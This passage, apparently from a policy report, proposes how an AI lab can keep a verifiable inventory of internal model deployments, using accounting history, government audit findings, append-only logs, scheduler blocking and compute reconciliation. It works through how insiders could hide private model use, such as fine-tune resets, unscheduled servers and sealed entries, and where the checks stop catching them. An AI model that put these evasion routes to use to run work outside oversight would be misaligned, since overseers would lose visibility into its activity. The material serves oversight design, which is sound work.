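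One of these entities, Chewco, dates from 1997. Andrew Fastow, later Enron's chief financial officer, first proposed to manage it himself. According to the February 2002 Powers report, commissioned by Enron's board, lawyers advised that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow and was not senior enough to trigger that disclosure, managed Chewco instead. Chewco also failed the 3% test, because cash from an Enron partnership secured part of the supposedly independent equity. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts to include Chewco and that partnership, which added more than $600 million to its reported debt for 2000.

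Kopper's appointment shows that if an AI rule requires only "senior executives" to declare their outside companies, an executive can evade it by having a deputy own one.

In 2003 the US accounting standards board introduced a test, based on control and risk, for when a company must consolidate another entity, meaning include it in its accounts. The board revised the test in 2009. Under the current version, an accountant first asks whether shareholders' votes determine who runs the entity. They may not if the entity has too little equity to support itself, or if its shareholders lack real power or are shielded from losses. In that case, a company must consolidate the entity if the company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and also bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant to the entity. If the votes do decide, the company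 that holds a majority of them normally consolidates the entity. International standards also combine power with exposure to gains and losses.

Companies found ways round the newer rules too. The 2003 version depended largely on who would bear most of an entity's expected losses, a calculated figure. Some banks kept their lending vehicles off the books by selling "expected loss notes" to outside investors, who took on most of the calculated loss for a modest sum. During the 2007 market crisis, banks supported many such vehicles anyway. The 2009 revision focused the test on power, but companies can divide power. If two unrelated companies must agree on every important decision, neither has power alone, and possibly neither will consolidate the entity.

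A disclosure rule can avoid that last problem by requiring an entry from every company that shares control of a joint venture. Accountants have to choose one parent or none, because two parents cannot each report the whole of the same debt as their own, but two companies can list the same AI model without causing a problem. A mismatch between the companies' entries would also be useful to a reviewer.

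Control and risk are still an imperfect guide to misuse by an executive, because consolidation rules are meant to show investors a company's debts and risks. If a chief executive wholly owns another company, directs it and personally bears its losses, the developer may have nothing to consolidate. Payments between the two companies might appear in the accounts as related-party transactions if they are large enough, but a cheap licence for a very capable model may not.

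### Three tests applied to four companies

Suppose the example lab deals with four companies. It owns 80% of the first, a research subsidiary that runs a copy of the lab's newest model. It owns 40% of the second, a joint venture that also runs a copy, and it appoints the venture's managers and bears most of the losses. The lab's chief executive personally owns the third, which licenses a copy and pays its own bills. A friend of his owns the fourth, a consultancy. The lab sets the consultancy's tasks and guarantees its losses. The consultancy has no copy of the lab's weights but has trained a smaller model on outputs from the lab's model.

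An ownership test covers a company if the lab owns more than half of it. A control test covers it if the lab directs its main activities and takes a significant share of its gains or losses. A "follows the weights" test covers anyone who holds or runs the lab's weights, or weights retrained from them, regardless of who owns the company.

| Company | Ownership test | Control test | "Follows the weights" test |
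|---|---|---|---|
| Research subsidiary | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Joint venture | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chief executive's own company | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Friend's consultancy | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The ownership test covers only the most obvious case. The control and weights tests together cover all four companies, so a rule should apply when a company meets either one. But none of the three tests would cover the chief executive's own company if it trained a smaller model on the lab's outputs, as the consultancy did, instead of licensing a copy of the lab's model.

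To fix this, the rule could treat any company controlled by an officer, or by an officer's close relative or direct report, as if the lab controlled it. It would also need to extend the weights test to distilled models, as New York's original act did. The rule would still miss a friend's company that the executive funds privately and that buys outputs as an ordinary customer, because no definition will cover that company without covering every other customer too. However, the lab's sales records would still show a small firm buying an unusually large volume of outputs.

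A law could require an outside company to report, but a charter or an employment contract binds only the lab, even if it names other companies. The lab should therefore have to record each transfer of a model to an outside company, including the recipient, the model version, the date and the name of the person who approved it. The licence can then require the recipient to supply its own inventory entries. If the recipient stops supplying them, the lab's staff can still see that a copy left and that nobody has accounted for its use since.

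### Partners, cloud providers and contractors

A test that applies wherever the weights go covers too much unless it is adjusted. A developer may sell its models through a cloud company that keeps copies in its own data centres and runs them for thousands of customers. Listing each customer would make the inventory unmanageable, and the cloud company is not a shadow team. But a partner with a copy may also use the model for its own purposes, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India through its own search engine.

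The rule can treat a partner's hosting of the lab's models and the partner's own use of them as separate activities. For hosting, one entry could list where the copies are, who can start them and how much computing capacity is set aside in total. For its own use, the partner would file the same entries that a department of the lab would. Where the two companies share revenue according to use, each has a financial reason to track that use, and a reviewer can compare their figures. The partner's own use may generate no customer payment, so it could appear as capacity that was busy but earned nothing.

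The rule should cover not only copies but also any machine that runs a covered model, whoever owns or leases it. A lab can rent servers from a cloud company in the name of a small subsidiary, and the chips in those servers will not be among the 100,000 the lab owns.

Under both states' laws, making a model available to a third party is not deployment if the "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. This exception is reasonable, because outside testers need access before release and requiring a public report for every test would discourage testing. But such access is not clearly the developer's own internal use either, so a friendly company that has been "evaluating" a model for eighteen months might appear in neither kind of report. A disclosure rule could leave testing unrestricted but require a list of all tests, with each evaluator's name, an end date and a sentence on what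 the evaluator delivered. Reviewers should ask about any evaluation that has no end date and has produced no findings.

If the rule counts only employees as users, a shadow team of fifteen contractors can go uncounted because a staffing agency pays them. The rule should count anyone with access to a covered model, whoever pays them. A reviewer could check the list of users against the agency's invoices, building passes and user accounts.

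It is harder to decide whether contractors should be able to read the inventory. If only employees can, an executive has a reason to give sensitive work to contractors, who won't be able to see that the project is missing. Opening the whole inventory to every contractor would make leaks much more likely. A reasonable compromise is to let contractors see the entries for the models they personally work with. A contractor who finds no entry for her project would then know it is missing, without learning about other projects.

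### Where research ends and use begins

An AI developer makes far more models than it uses. Researchers save many versions during training, try them briefly and delete most of them. Requiring a full entry for each would waste their time and make the important entries hard to find. But if research is entirely exempt, an executive can call a private project an experiment to avoid disclosing it. The label may be true at first. Kwon and Casper note that a company can gradually come to rely on an experimental model without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

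The existing exemptions are fairly narrow. Article 2(6) of the EU's AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, and they read this exclusion as ending once the system is doing real work. California has no general research exemption. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, along with Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. The greater risk in both states is that a company will decide that its research use is not "extensive".

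Kwon and Casper compare two kinds of test for deciding which systems a rule covers. A functional test is based on what the system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or runs it with reduced safeguards. This targets the right thing but depends on the company's own description. A mechanical test uses a numerical limit, such as one on the total computing used for inference. This is easier to verify but may not track the danger.

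Suppose the example lab requires a full entry once a model has used 2,000 chip-hours of inference. A model running day and night on one eight-chip server uses 192 chip-hours a day and would pass the limit on the eleventh day. An executive's private assistant that occupies the same server for three hours a day uses 24 chip-hours a day and would take 84 days. If the count restarts with each new fine-tune, fine-tuning the assistant every thirty days would keep the count from ever exceeding 720 chip-hours. The lab can prevent this by adding up inference across all the versions that the same group of people uses, but a two-month project running three hours a day would still end before it reached the limit.

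A threshold should therefore determine how much detail an entry needs, but not whether one is required. The lab's software could automatically create a minimal entry whenever someone starts a model, recording the parent model, the team and an expiry date. Most entries would lapse within days, so a model labelled an experiment but renewed eleven times would stand out, and a colleague could ask what it is for.

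## Building a deployment inventory whose completeness can be checked

Software can create an inventory entry each time someone uses it to start a model. If someone starts a model another way, the inventory looks the same as if that model did not exist. Auditors dealt with this problem long before AI, and they use different tests for missing items than for false ones.

### Why a list cannot prove its own completeness

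The PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, distinguishes existence from completeness in its audit-evidence standard, *AS 1105*. Existence means the assets and debts in a company's accounts are real, and completeness means nothing is missing from the accounts. In a deployment inventory, confirming that a listed model exists is part of checking accuracy.

To test whether a list is complete, an auditor has to start from evidence outside the list and check that the items found there are on it. Starting from the list tests only whether its entries are accurate. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, gives the example of money that a company owes its suppliers. Checking the recorded debts against invoices confirms only that those debts are valid. To find unrecorded debts, an auditor should look at payments and invoices from after the end of the year, because a payment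 in January may settle a December debt that nobody recorded.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran both tests on Air Force equipment held by contractors and reported the results in *DOD Financial Management* (2026). At Sheppard Air Force Base in Texas, the auditors verified every item they had sampled from the records, so a test of accuracy alone would have found no errors. But when they picked 17 items on the site and looked for them in the records, they could not trace two. One had a wrong label, and the other was not in the records.

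The records for a contractor's site in San Antonio were much worse. Of 68 items GAO sampled from them, 31 had errors, and the auditors could not trace 27 of the 36 items they picked on site. In six of those 27 cases, the Air Force's system had several listings under the same stock number and no serial numbers to tell them apart. An AI inventory that identified models only by product name would have the same weakness, because an unlisted fine-tuned copy would seem to match the entry for the original.

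GAO could generalise from the items it sampled from the records, but not from those it picked on site. Auditors can draw a random sample from a list, but nobody has a list of what is missing from it. A completeness test can therefore prove that an inventory has gaps, but a clean result shows only that the auditors found no gaps in the places they checked.

Under the PCAOB standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion. A developer's computing records are an obvious place for an auditor to start, but the auditor can check the inventory against them only if the inventory's entries include comparable figures.

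### How mandatory inventories have fared

Governments have already required AI inventories, and the results suggest that people who list their own systems leave gaps even when they have little to hide. US federal agencies have had to publish theirs under an executive order from December 2020 and, later, an act of Congress. For the 2022 fiscal year, GAO found that five agencies provided comprehensive information and the other 15 provided some incomplete or inaccurate data. At 11 agencies, reported uses then rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These totals don't separate new uses of AI from better reporting of existing ones.

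The most detailed evidence concerns the IRS, the US tax agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses in the agency's internal inventory in June 2025, up from ten reported in August 2022. But 43 uses that began before August 2022 entered the inventory only in 2023 or later. The reporting requirements changed in between, so some of these may not have belonged on the first list. The agency also began work in November 2022 on a tool that identifies possible insider threats among users of its systems, but did not list it until June 2025.

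Other uses were missing from the list altogether, and GAO found them by reading documents and interviewing officials. The agency's criminal investigators had several contracted tools that gather information online to help build cases. Another contractor, ID.me, used AI to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials told GAO they had not known this. By May 2025 the procurement office had not reviewed existing contracts for AI. Its officials warned that a keyword search could miss some, because a contract may describe the result the agency is paying for rather than the technology. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and clarified its policy in February 2026.

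The Small Business Administration published no inventory until March 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report from May, agency officials could not determine why and cited missing documentation and staff turnover. ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting, reports that Senator Joni Ernst had already written to the agency in 2024 to ask why it had not reported certain uses of AI, although it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes.

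New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer parallel to a corporate disclosure rule, because it applies to companies that may prefer not to disclose. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, post the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell students searched for the audit results and notices in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers confirmed audit reports for 18 employers and notices for 13.

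These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies to software that "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. That depends partly on how much weight the employer gives to the software's score, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer without a posted report might use no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. *Null Compliance* lists seven such possibilities. Its title is the researchers' term for a missing document that outsiders cannot interpret.

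The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. But the state comptroller's audit of December 2025 also found serious problems and called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A newsletter from the comptroller, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explained that the city had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. According to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the state examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

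The city has had similar difficulty with its own agencies. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that in August the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and relied on the agencies to report their own. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That may be true, but the report could still have left some out.

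A developer could avoid New York's problem by recording exemptions in the inventory and having a reviewer outside the team accept or reject each one. A team with no entry would then be in breach, even if it believed the rule did not apply to it. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute also suggested that exemptions should be recorded.

### What counts as one deployment

The IRS developed a model to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later used it to choose returns for audits based on the risk of noncompliance, and all three uses shared one inventory entry. GAO thought each use should have its own entry because each could carry different risks, but IRS officials said the uses had a similar goal. GAO's approach is safer for a staff disclosure rule. If everyone who uses a popular model shares one entry, a description of what everyone else does will also cover an executive's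 private use.

A company can define a deployment as one set of weights, running under one set of standing instructions, for one group of users and one purpose. New weights should get a new entry that names the parent model, but a team that fine-tunes a model every night could keep one entry for the series, with a line for each version, as long as the users and purpose stay the same. Tracking copies of the weights requires separate records.

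Prompts change too often for every edit to need a new entry. The software can save each edit, with its author and approver, as a new version of the existing entry. A new entry should be required when an edit changes the purpose, the users, what the model will refuse or whose interests it is supposed to serve. If a chip-design group corrects the name of a programming language in its prompt, a new version is enough, but telling the same model to prepare a manager's arguments for a board meeting requires a new entry.

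Personal settings are harder to handle. If all 3,000 employees of the example lab could save instructions for a general office assistant, a strict rule would produce up to 3,000 nearly identical entries. The lab could use one entry for all of them if everyone has the same weights, safeguards and computing limit. An executive would then need a separate entry to get more computing power or fewer refusals, but not to use the standard assistant for private purposes. This leaves a gap, but a limited one, because the executive would have no more capability than any other employee.

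### Which fields staff need

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* is the best published starting point for the inventory's fields. Its table lists 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Most of them concern the developer's practices as a whole, such as the kinds of task its internal models do, but an inventory needs answers for each deployment. It also needs some information that the table leaves out.

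| Inventory field | In the paper's table? | What staff could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and parent model | Yes, as the relation to public models | Tell a fine-tuned copy from the original |
| Full standing instructions | No | See whose interests the model should serve |
| Tasks and purpose | Yes, as general kinds of task | Compare the entry with the team's visible work |
| Users and approver | Partly, as approximate numbers and seniority | Report a user or approver who is missing |
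| Time the model works unsupervised | Yes | Judge how few people the project needs |
| Safeguards, including refusals | Partly, as safety mitigations | Notice a version with fewer restrictions |
| Computing limit | Partly, as a share of all internal inference | Compare the limit with the machines in use |
| Start, expiry and renewal dates | No | Notice a trial that never ends |

Staff do not need everything in the paper's table. Scores on tests of coding or AI research describe a model rather than a particular use of it, so the inventory could link to them. Detailed results of attacks on the company's safeguards should stay with a smaller group, because they could help someone defeat those safeguards.

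Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers start with four disclosures: the worrying behaviour they monitor and how they plan to respond, the difference in capability between internal and public models, the safeguards on internal models, and the share of changes to the training process that human experts review. None of these would reveal who is using a model. They also considered asking for the number of active deployments and how long each had run, but ranked both lower. This ranking is reasonable for a regulator worried mainly about what the models might do, but staff checking an inventory need the number of deployments to tell whether any are missing.

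The paper proposes a report after every significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The developer would decide which changes were significant, so a private project could start and finish within ten weeks without appearing in any report. A live inventory would avoid this if each deployment had to be entered before the model ran. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a developer's reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because written reports can later contradict them. That may hold for a company that expects to deal with regulators for years, but it is less reassuring about an executive who only needs to hide a single project for a few months.

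### Asking managers or blocking unlisted jobs

Having managers declare what their teams run is the simplest way to fill an inventory, but an executive's shadow team would not declare its project. The IRS relied on this method, and some uses took years to appear. Managers do know what a project is for, and they can list a model on another company's servers as easily as one on their own.

The alternative is to require an entry before the model can run. Large computing centres use scheduling software to decide which jobs run on which machines. The example lab could set its scheduler to require an entry number with every job. The scheduler would start the job only if the entry was current, the requester was a listed user, the weights and instructions matched the entry, and the job was within its computing limit. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, already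 has a similar checkpoint, called admission control, that can reject requests that break a policy.

The two methods work best together. The scheduler could create a minimal entry immediately, then stop the job if a manager did not add its purpose and other details within three days. In 2025 the IRS also accepted partial entries, some with only a name, contacts and a business unit, because officials preferred them to no entry at all. They were right, since a reviewer can ask for missing details only if the project has an entry.

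Automatic blocking makes it much harder to leave out a deployment by accident. Deliberate evasion would then depend on exceptions and on the people who administer the scheduler. Some exceptions are necessary. If the inventory software failed at night and every job stopped, the example lab would have 100,000 idle chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would lose $200,000 an hour, so its engineers would reasonably want an emergency override. Administrators also need to repair servers, test the scheduler and change the scheduler's rules. They ultimately report to the chief executive.

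The lab should therefore treat the exceptions as part of the inventory. Each use of the emergency override would get its own entry, with a name, a reason and an expiry time. A change to the scheduler's rules would need approval from two people, at least one of them outside the chief executive's control, and staff would see that the change had happened. The lab would also publish the number of servers that the scheduler does not control, so that staff could ask what those servers were doing. If the scheduler controlled 12,300 of the 12,500 servers, the other 200 would contain 1,600 chips, more than enough for a private project using 1% of the lab's total.

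Even if the scheduler blocks unlisted jobs, someone could run private work under a vague entry such as "general research support". The scheduler can detect weights or instructions that differ from those listed, but it cannot determine whether an ordinary-looking request serves the company. A reviewer would have to check this by reading the requests or talking to the people making them.

### Records that no one can quietly delete

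Even a properly made entry can later disappear or change. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that took down its bias audit before the students began their search. Others had saved a copy, which showed results below a common warning threshold for discrimination in two demographic areas. The researchers could not tell why the employer had removed the audit, and the employer did not reply to them. In another case, FedScoop found that the US Department of Homeland Security had lowered the impact rating of some AI uses in an updated inventory. One was an identity tool for travellers, and the agency responsible gave no justification. Readers could see the change because the department had published the earlier version.

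An append-only log gives the same protection without relying on someone to have kept a copy. People can add to it, but they cannot remove or alter an earlier entry without leaving evidence. It relies on fingerprints, also called hashes, which are short strings of characters that software computes from a text. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, a small change produces a completely different one, and no one has a practical way to write another text that matches. For an inventory, the log would work as follows:

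1. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry. If the log contains entries A, B, C and D, it has four fingerprints.
2. It combines the fingerprints of A and B and computes a new fingerprint from the pair, then does the same for C and D. From those two results it computes a single fingerprint for the whole log, called the root.
3. The lab sends the root to all staff every day, and to an outside auditor who keeps every copy.
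4. If someone later deletes or rewrites C, its fingerprint changes. This changes the fingerprint for C and D together and then the root, which no longer matches the auditor's copy.
5. When the lab adds entries, the software supplies a short proof that the new log contains all of the old one in its original order.

An employee can also confirm that the log includes a particular entry without seeing the others. To check C, she needs only the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B, which her computer can combine with C's fingerprint to work out the root. The check requires about ten fingerprints for a log of 1,000 entries and about twenty for a log of a million.

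The web has used this method for years in a system called Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a secure website, it relies on a certificate from an approved company to confirm the site is genuine. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, created false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used one to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google engineers then designed public append-only logs of certificates. An issuer submits each certificate to a log and gets a signed receipt, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time, usually a day. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

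In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then a major issuer, had created a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec reported 23 improper test certificates. Google could show from outside the company that this count was incomplete, because it found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec then identified another 164 for real websites and more than 2,000 for unregistered domains.

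A log alone can't reveal a deployment that no one entered. Certificate Transparency works because browsers enforce it. Chrome has rejected new public certificates without log receipts since 2018, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. The example lab could get the same effect if its scheduler would not start a job without a receipt from the inventory log. But the lab would run both the scheduler and the log, whereas browser makers are mostly separate from the companies that issue certificates. The lab could even show staff and the auditor different versions of the log, which they would detect only if they compared roots. This would be much riskier for the lab if an employee kept last month's root and occasionally checked it with the auditor.

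A permanent log can also preserve data the lab has good reason to delete, such as personal information someone entered by mistake. To avoid this, the lab can keep the text in an ordinary database and put only its fingerprint in the log. If the lab later deletes the text, staff will see a fingerprint with no matching text and can ask who approved the deletion.

### Sealed entries for confidential projects

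A sealed entry is an inventory line whose existence and size all staff can see, but only named reviewers can see its content. For example, staff at the example lab might see that sealed entry 212 concerns an unreleased product, involves 11 to 20 people, may use up to 300 chips and expires on 1 June. They would also see who requested and reviewed the seal. Only the reviewers would see the model, the instructions, the users and the purpose.

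People sometimes leave sensitive work off a list because they have no safe way to include it. IRS criminal investigators told GAO that they might have left out some tools because listing them would have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested that the agency include high-level descriptions in its main inventory and keep a separate, more detailed one. With this option, confidentiality is no longer a reason to omit a tool entirely.

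Members of a sealed project could also check the size given in its entry. An engineer whose project uses 1,000 chips would know that entry 212 did not describe it accurately if the entry allowed only 300. For this to work, the lab would have to give every member of a sealed project its entry number. A member who never received one would have reason to suspect an off-books deployment.

The log should include a fingerprint of the sealed content, so that no one can rewrite it unnoticed before a later investigation. But a plain fingerprint could leak a secret. Colleagues who suspected that the project was about buying a particular company could compute fingerprints of likely descriptions until one matched. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint and giving that number only to the reviewers.

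Companies have two serious objections even to this limited disclosure. One is that it could expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that how a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, and they suggest publishing summaries or giving the details to outsiders under confidentiality agreements. The other is security, because a spy inside the company could infer from a large sealed entry which project is most worth stealing. The lab can reduce both risks by showing staff broad size ranges and leaving out the names of team members, while giving reviewers exact figures. Wider ranges protect secrets better, but they make it easier to understate a project's size.

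In rare cases, such as classified government work, the law may forbid the company to acknowledge a project. The inventory could combine all such work in one line that gives only the total computing power. If even that were illegal, a reviewer with the necessary clearance would have to check the work, and the rest of the staff would be relying on that reviewer.

The greater danger over time is that sealing becomes routine. If half of the example lab's entries were sealed, one more would not stand out. Exceptions can cover more than half of a list. Of the 126 uses in the IRS inventory, 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt research projects. These uses were withheld from the public, not from the agency's own staff, and GAO did not find that the agency had withheld them improperly.

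The lab could limit this by having each seal expire after 90 days unless the reviewers renew it, and by capping sealed work at, say, 5% of the chips it uses for inference. The cap should apply to all sealed projects combined, so that an executive can't avoid it by dividing a large project into several small ones. Staff should also see how many requests the reviewers refused. If the reviewers approved all eighty requests in a year, staff could reasonably doubt that they were reading them closely.

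Sealed entries with a careless reviewer could be worse than no sealed entries, because colleagues who noticed a secretive team would assume someone had already checked it. The chief executive should therefore not be able to choose or remove all the reviewers. At least one could be elected by staff or appointed by an outside body, with the power to open any sealed entry without asking the person who requested the seal.

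## Checking the inventory against computing records

A model missing from the inventory still has to run on computers, which can leave traces in computing logs or bills. Reconciliation tests whether the inventory is complete by comparing it with records like these, which people made independently for another purpose.

### What unlogged inference still uses

A private project may have no log, or its log may exist only on a server that an executive's assistant controls. Either way, the project uses chip time, electricity, network capacity and money.

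Suppose someone at the example lab runs a model on one eight-chip server for a 30-day month. That takes 5,760 chip-hours, worth $11,520 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. If the server draws 10 kilowatts, it uses 7,200 kilowatt-hours, about as much as eight American homes use in a month. But the lab owns its chips, so it gets no invoice for the extra use. The only sign is that other teams can't use the server, which the engineers who allocate servers are more likely to notice than the accountants.

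Network traffic is a weaker clue. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token (a word or part of a word) it sends. Someone who received a million tokens a day would therefore add about 200 megabytes to the lab's daily traffic, less than a long video call.

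### Four places to keep a log

An employee's request usually passes through several programs, and the lab can keep a log at each one. She types the request into an application, such as a chat window or a coding tool. The application sends it to a gateway, a shared entry point that checks her account and forwards the request to the right model. Serving software, which has already loaded the model's weights, then runs the model on the hardware to produce the answer.

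| Place | What the log can record | Who could switch it off | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | User, project and full conversation | The team that runs the application | High |
| Gateway | Account, model version, time and number of tokens, with the text if the lab chooses | Gateway administrators | Low for totals, high for text |
| Serving software | Weights loaded, instructions received and number of tokens | Anyone who can change the server's settings | Low for totals, high for text |
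| Hardware | Busy time, power, temperature and memory use | Data-centre administrators, unless an auditor owns the meter | Very low |

Application logs give the best evidence of what the work was for, but they miss calls that people make to the model from their own programs. A gateway log includes those calls, but not calls to a copy of the model running on a server outside the gateway. The serving software is present wherever the model runs, but whoever starts a private copy can turn off its logging. Hardware use is the hardest to avoid, but records of it don't identify the user or the question.

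The lab's own staff can also interfere with hardware records. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) compares the counters built into chips with a current probe that an auditor owns and clamps to the power supply. The counters report measurements including power, temperature and clock speed, and update tens of times a second. The probe measures only current, but at megahertz rates, and its readings do not pass through software that the lab controls. Probes on 100,000 chips would be expensive, so a lab would more plausibly use the counters everywhere and check them with meters on each rack or server.

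Some newer chips make the contents of a job harder to log. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a mode that encrypts a job's memory with keys the machine's operator never holds. This protects weights and prompts from spies, but it also prevents an administrator from inspecting a job they suspect is part of a private project. The mode also produces an attestation, a signed report that lets an outsider verify the hardware and the software it started. A disclosure rule could allow encrypted jobs only if their attestations go to the inventory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that signed reports give more confidence that a measurement came from the intended machine.

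Reviewers can easily check these logs against each other by comparing token totals, which software can count exactly. If the serving software produced 400 trillion tokens in a month and the gateway returned 398 trillion, 2 trillion are unaccounted for. Tests and interrupted requests might explain the difference, and a reviewer can ask for a list of them. Each logging program should also send a short signal every minute, even when it has nothing to report, so that switching it off leaves a dated gap. The signals should go to a log that the chief executive's staff cannot edit.

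*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists interaction logging as one safeguard a developer could report. But a developer could truthfully report that it logs internal use even if it exempts five accounts. The inventory should therefore list every account exempt from logging, with the name of the person who approved the exemption.

### Keeping totals or keeping the text

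A reviewer who can read the requests sent to a model can tell whether people are using it to test software or to plan a fight with the board, which token totals can't show. However, employees also ask AI assistants about illnesses, pay disputes and problems with their managers, and some will use one to draft a complaint about the chief executive. If the chief executive's staff can search the text, they could use it to find the employees whose reports the disclosure rule depends on.

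Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss the same problem for treaty inspections in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their options include keeping text for only a few days, encrypting it in a secure data centre, letting large customers store their own, and keeping only a random sample. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference, so cost is not a good reason to discard all the text.

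The reviewer has to choose which requests to read after the lab has handled them, because a lab that knew the choice in advance could handle those requests differently. Baker and colleagues suggest that the reviewer choose from fingerprints of the data without seeing the text, and that the lab then keep only the chosen items. This works for catching a widespread practice, but a small private project might not appear in the sample.

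The example lab could reasonably show all staff the token totals for each inventory entry and keep the encrypted text for 90 days. A few days would be too short if reviewers reconcile the records once a month. Opening the text would require two reviewers, at least one of them outside the chief executive's control. Some AI companies offer customers a "zero data retention" option. There may be good reasons to allow it for some internal work, such as legal advice, but the token totals should still go into the log.

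### The unexplained residual

With these records a reviewer can do a simple subtraction for the whole fleet. The unexplained residual is the computing use left over after all declared work, idle time and known overhead:

residual = available chip-hours − declared jobs − idle time − overhead

The available chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The example lab has 100,000 chips, so a 30-day month has 72 million chip-hours. Suppose declared jobs used 57.6 million, chips stood idle for 10.08 million, and overhead such as repairs, restarts and health checks took 3.6 million. That leaves a residual of 720,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the total.

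Whether that is suspicious depends on how accurate the records are. Suppose the residual has a standard error of 0.5% of the fleet, or 360,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 500 chips running all month. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off at 1.08 million chip-hours, or 1,500 chips, so the residual of 720,000 would not trigger it. A private project using 1% of the chips, or 125 servers, could therefore run every month without setting off the alarm.

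Three standard errors is also a lenient limit for a monthly test. If the errors are normally distributed, an honest lab would have a false alarm about once in 60 years. At two standard errors, it would have one about every four years, and the alarm would go off at 1,000 chips instead of 1,500. One unnecessary investigation every four years is a small burden for a company with 3,000 staff. Even at this lower limit, hidden use exactly equal to the alarm level would trigger an alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the measured amount as to raise it.

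Adding up a year of monthly data also helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel. The three-error alarm would then correspond to about 430 chips in steady use. But if the software overstates idle time by the same amount every month, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

Each term in the subtraction therefore needs its own check. For example, *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes a cluster where software samples chip use every minute and counts a machine as idle if its use stays below 5% for 30 minutes. This rule is sensible for finding wasted capacity, but it would miss hidden work on a server running at 4% all month. A team could also hide work in the overhead term if it can label a server "under repair" without a repair ticket.

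### What one server can do

A single eight-chip server is 0.008% of the example lab's fleet. Reaching the three-error alarm would take more than 187 such servers, so the residual cannot reveal just one.

Cankaya and colleagues assume in one calculation that each chip in a large inference cluster produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, an eight-chip server would produce about 1.4 billion tokens a day, or roughly a billion English words. An executive who wanted a million tokens a day for private legal and political advice would need about a minute of the server's time. The figure is for a cluster running at full capacity, with many requests at once. A very large model might be ten times slower, in which case the advice would take about ten minutes.

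The 1,500 chips, just too few to trigger the alarm, could do far more, producing 3 million tokens a second, enough for 30,000 AI agents writing 100 tokens a second each. Even if the model were ten times slower, they could run 3,000 agents, as many as the lab has staff. That many hidden agents could do much of what Forethought fears.

A secret frontier training run is easier to catch. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1,500 chips would take more than five years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Finishing in six months would take about 16,000 chips, more than ten times the alarm level. The residual is therefore useful for detecting a secret frontier model, but poor at detecting private use of a model the lab already has.

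### Matching jobs to individual servers

Reviewers can find much smaller projects by comparing records server by server instead of adding them up. The scheduler records which listed job each server should be running, and the chip counters show whether the server is busy. A server that is busy for three hours a day with no listed job would show up on the first day, even though it uses only 0.001% of the fleet's monthly chip-hours.

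Some mismatches will be innocent. An engineer may be testing a repaired machine, or a job may have finished late. If 0.1% of the 12,500 servers had such a mismatch each day, the lab would have to explain about twelve a day. Software could close most of them by matching them to repair tickets, and reviewers could look for servers or people that appear repeatedly in the mismatches.

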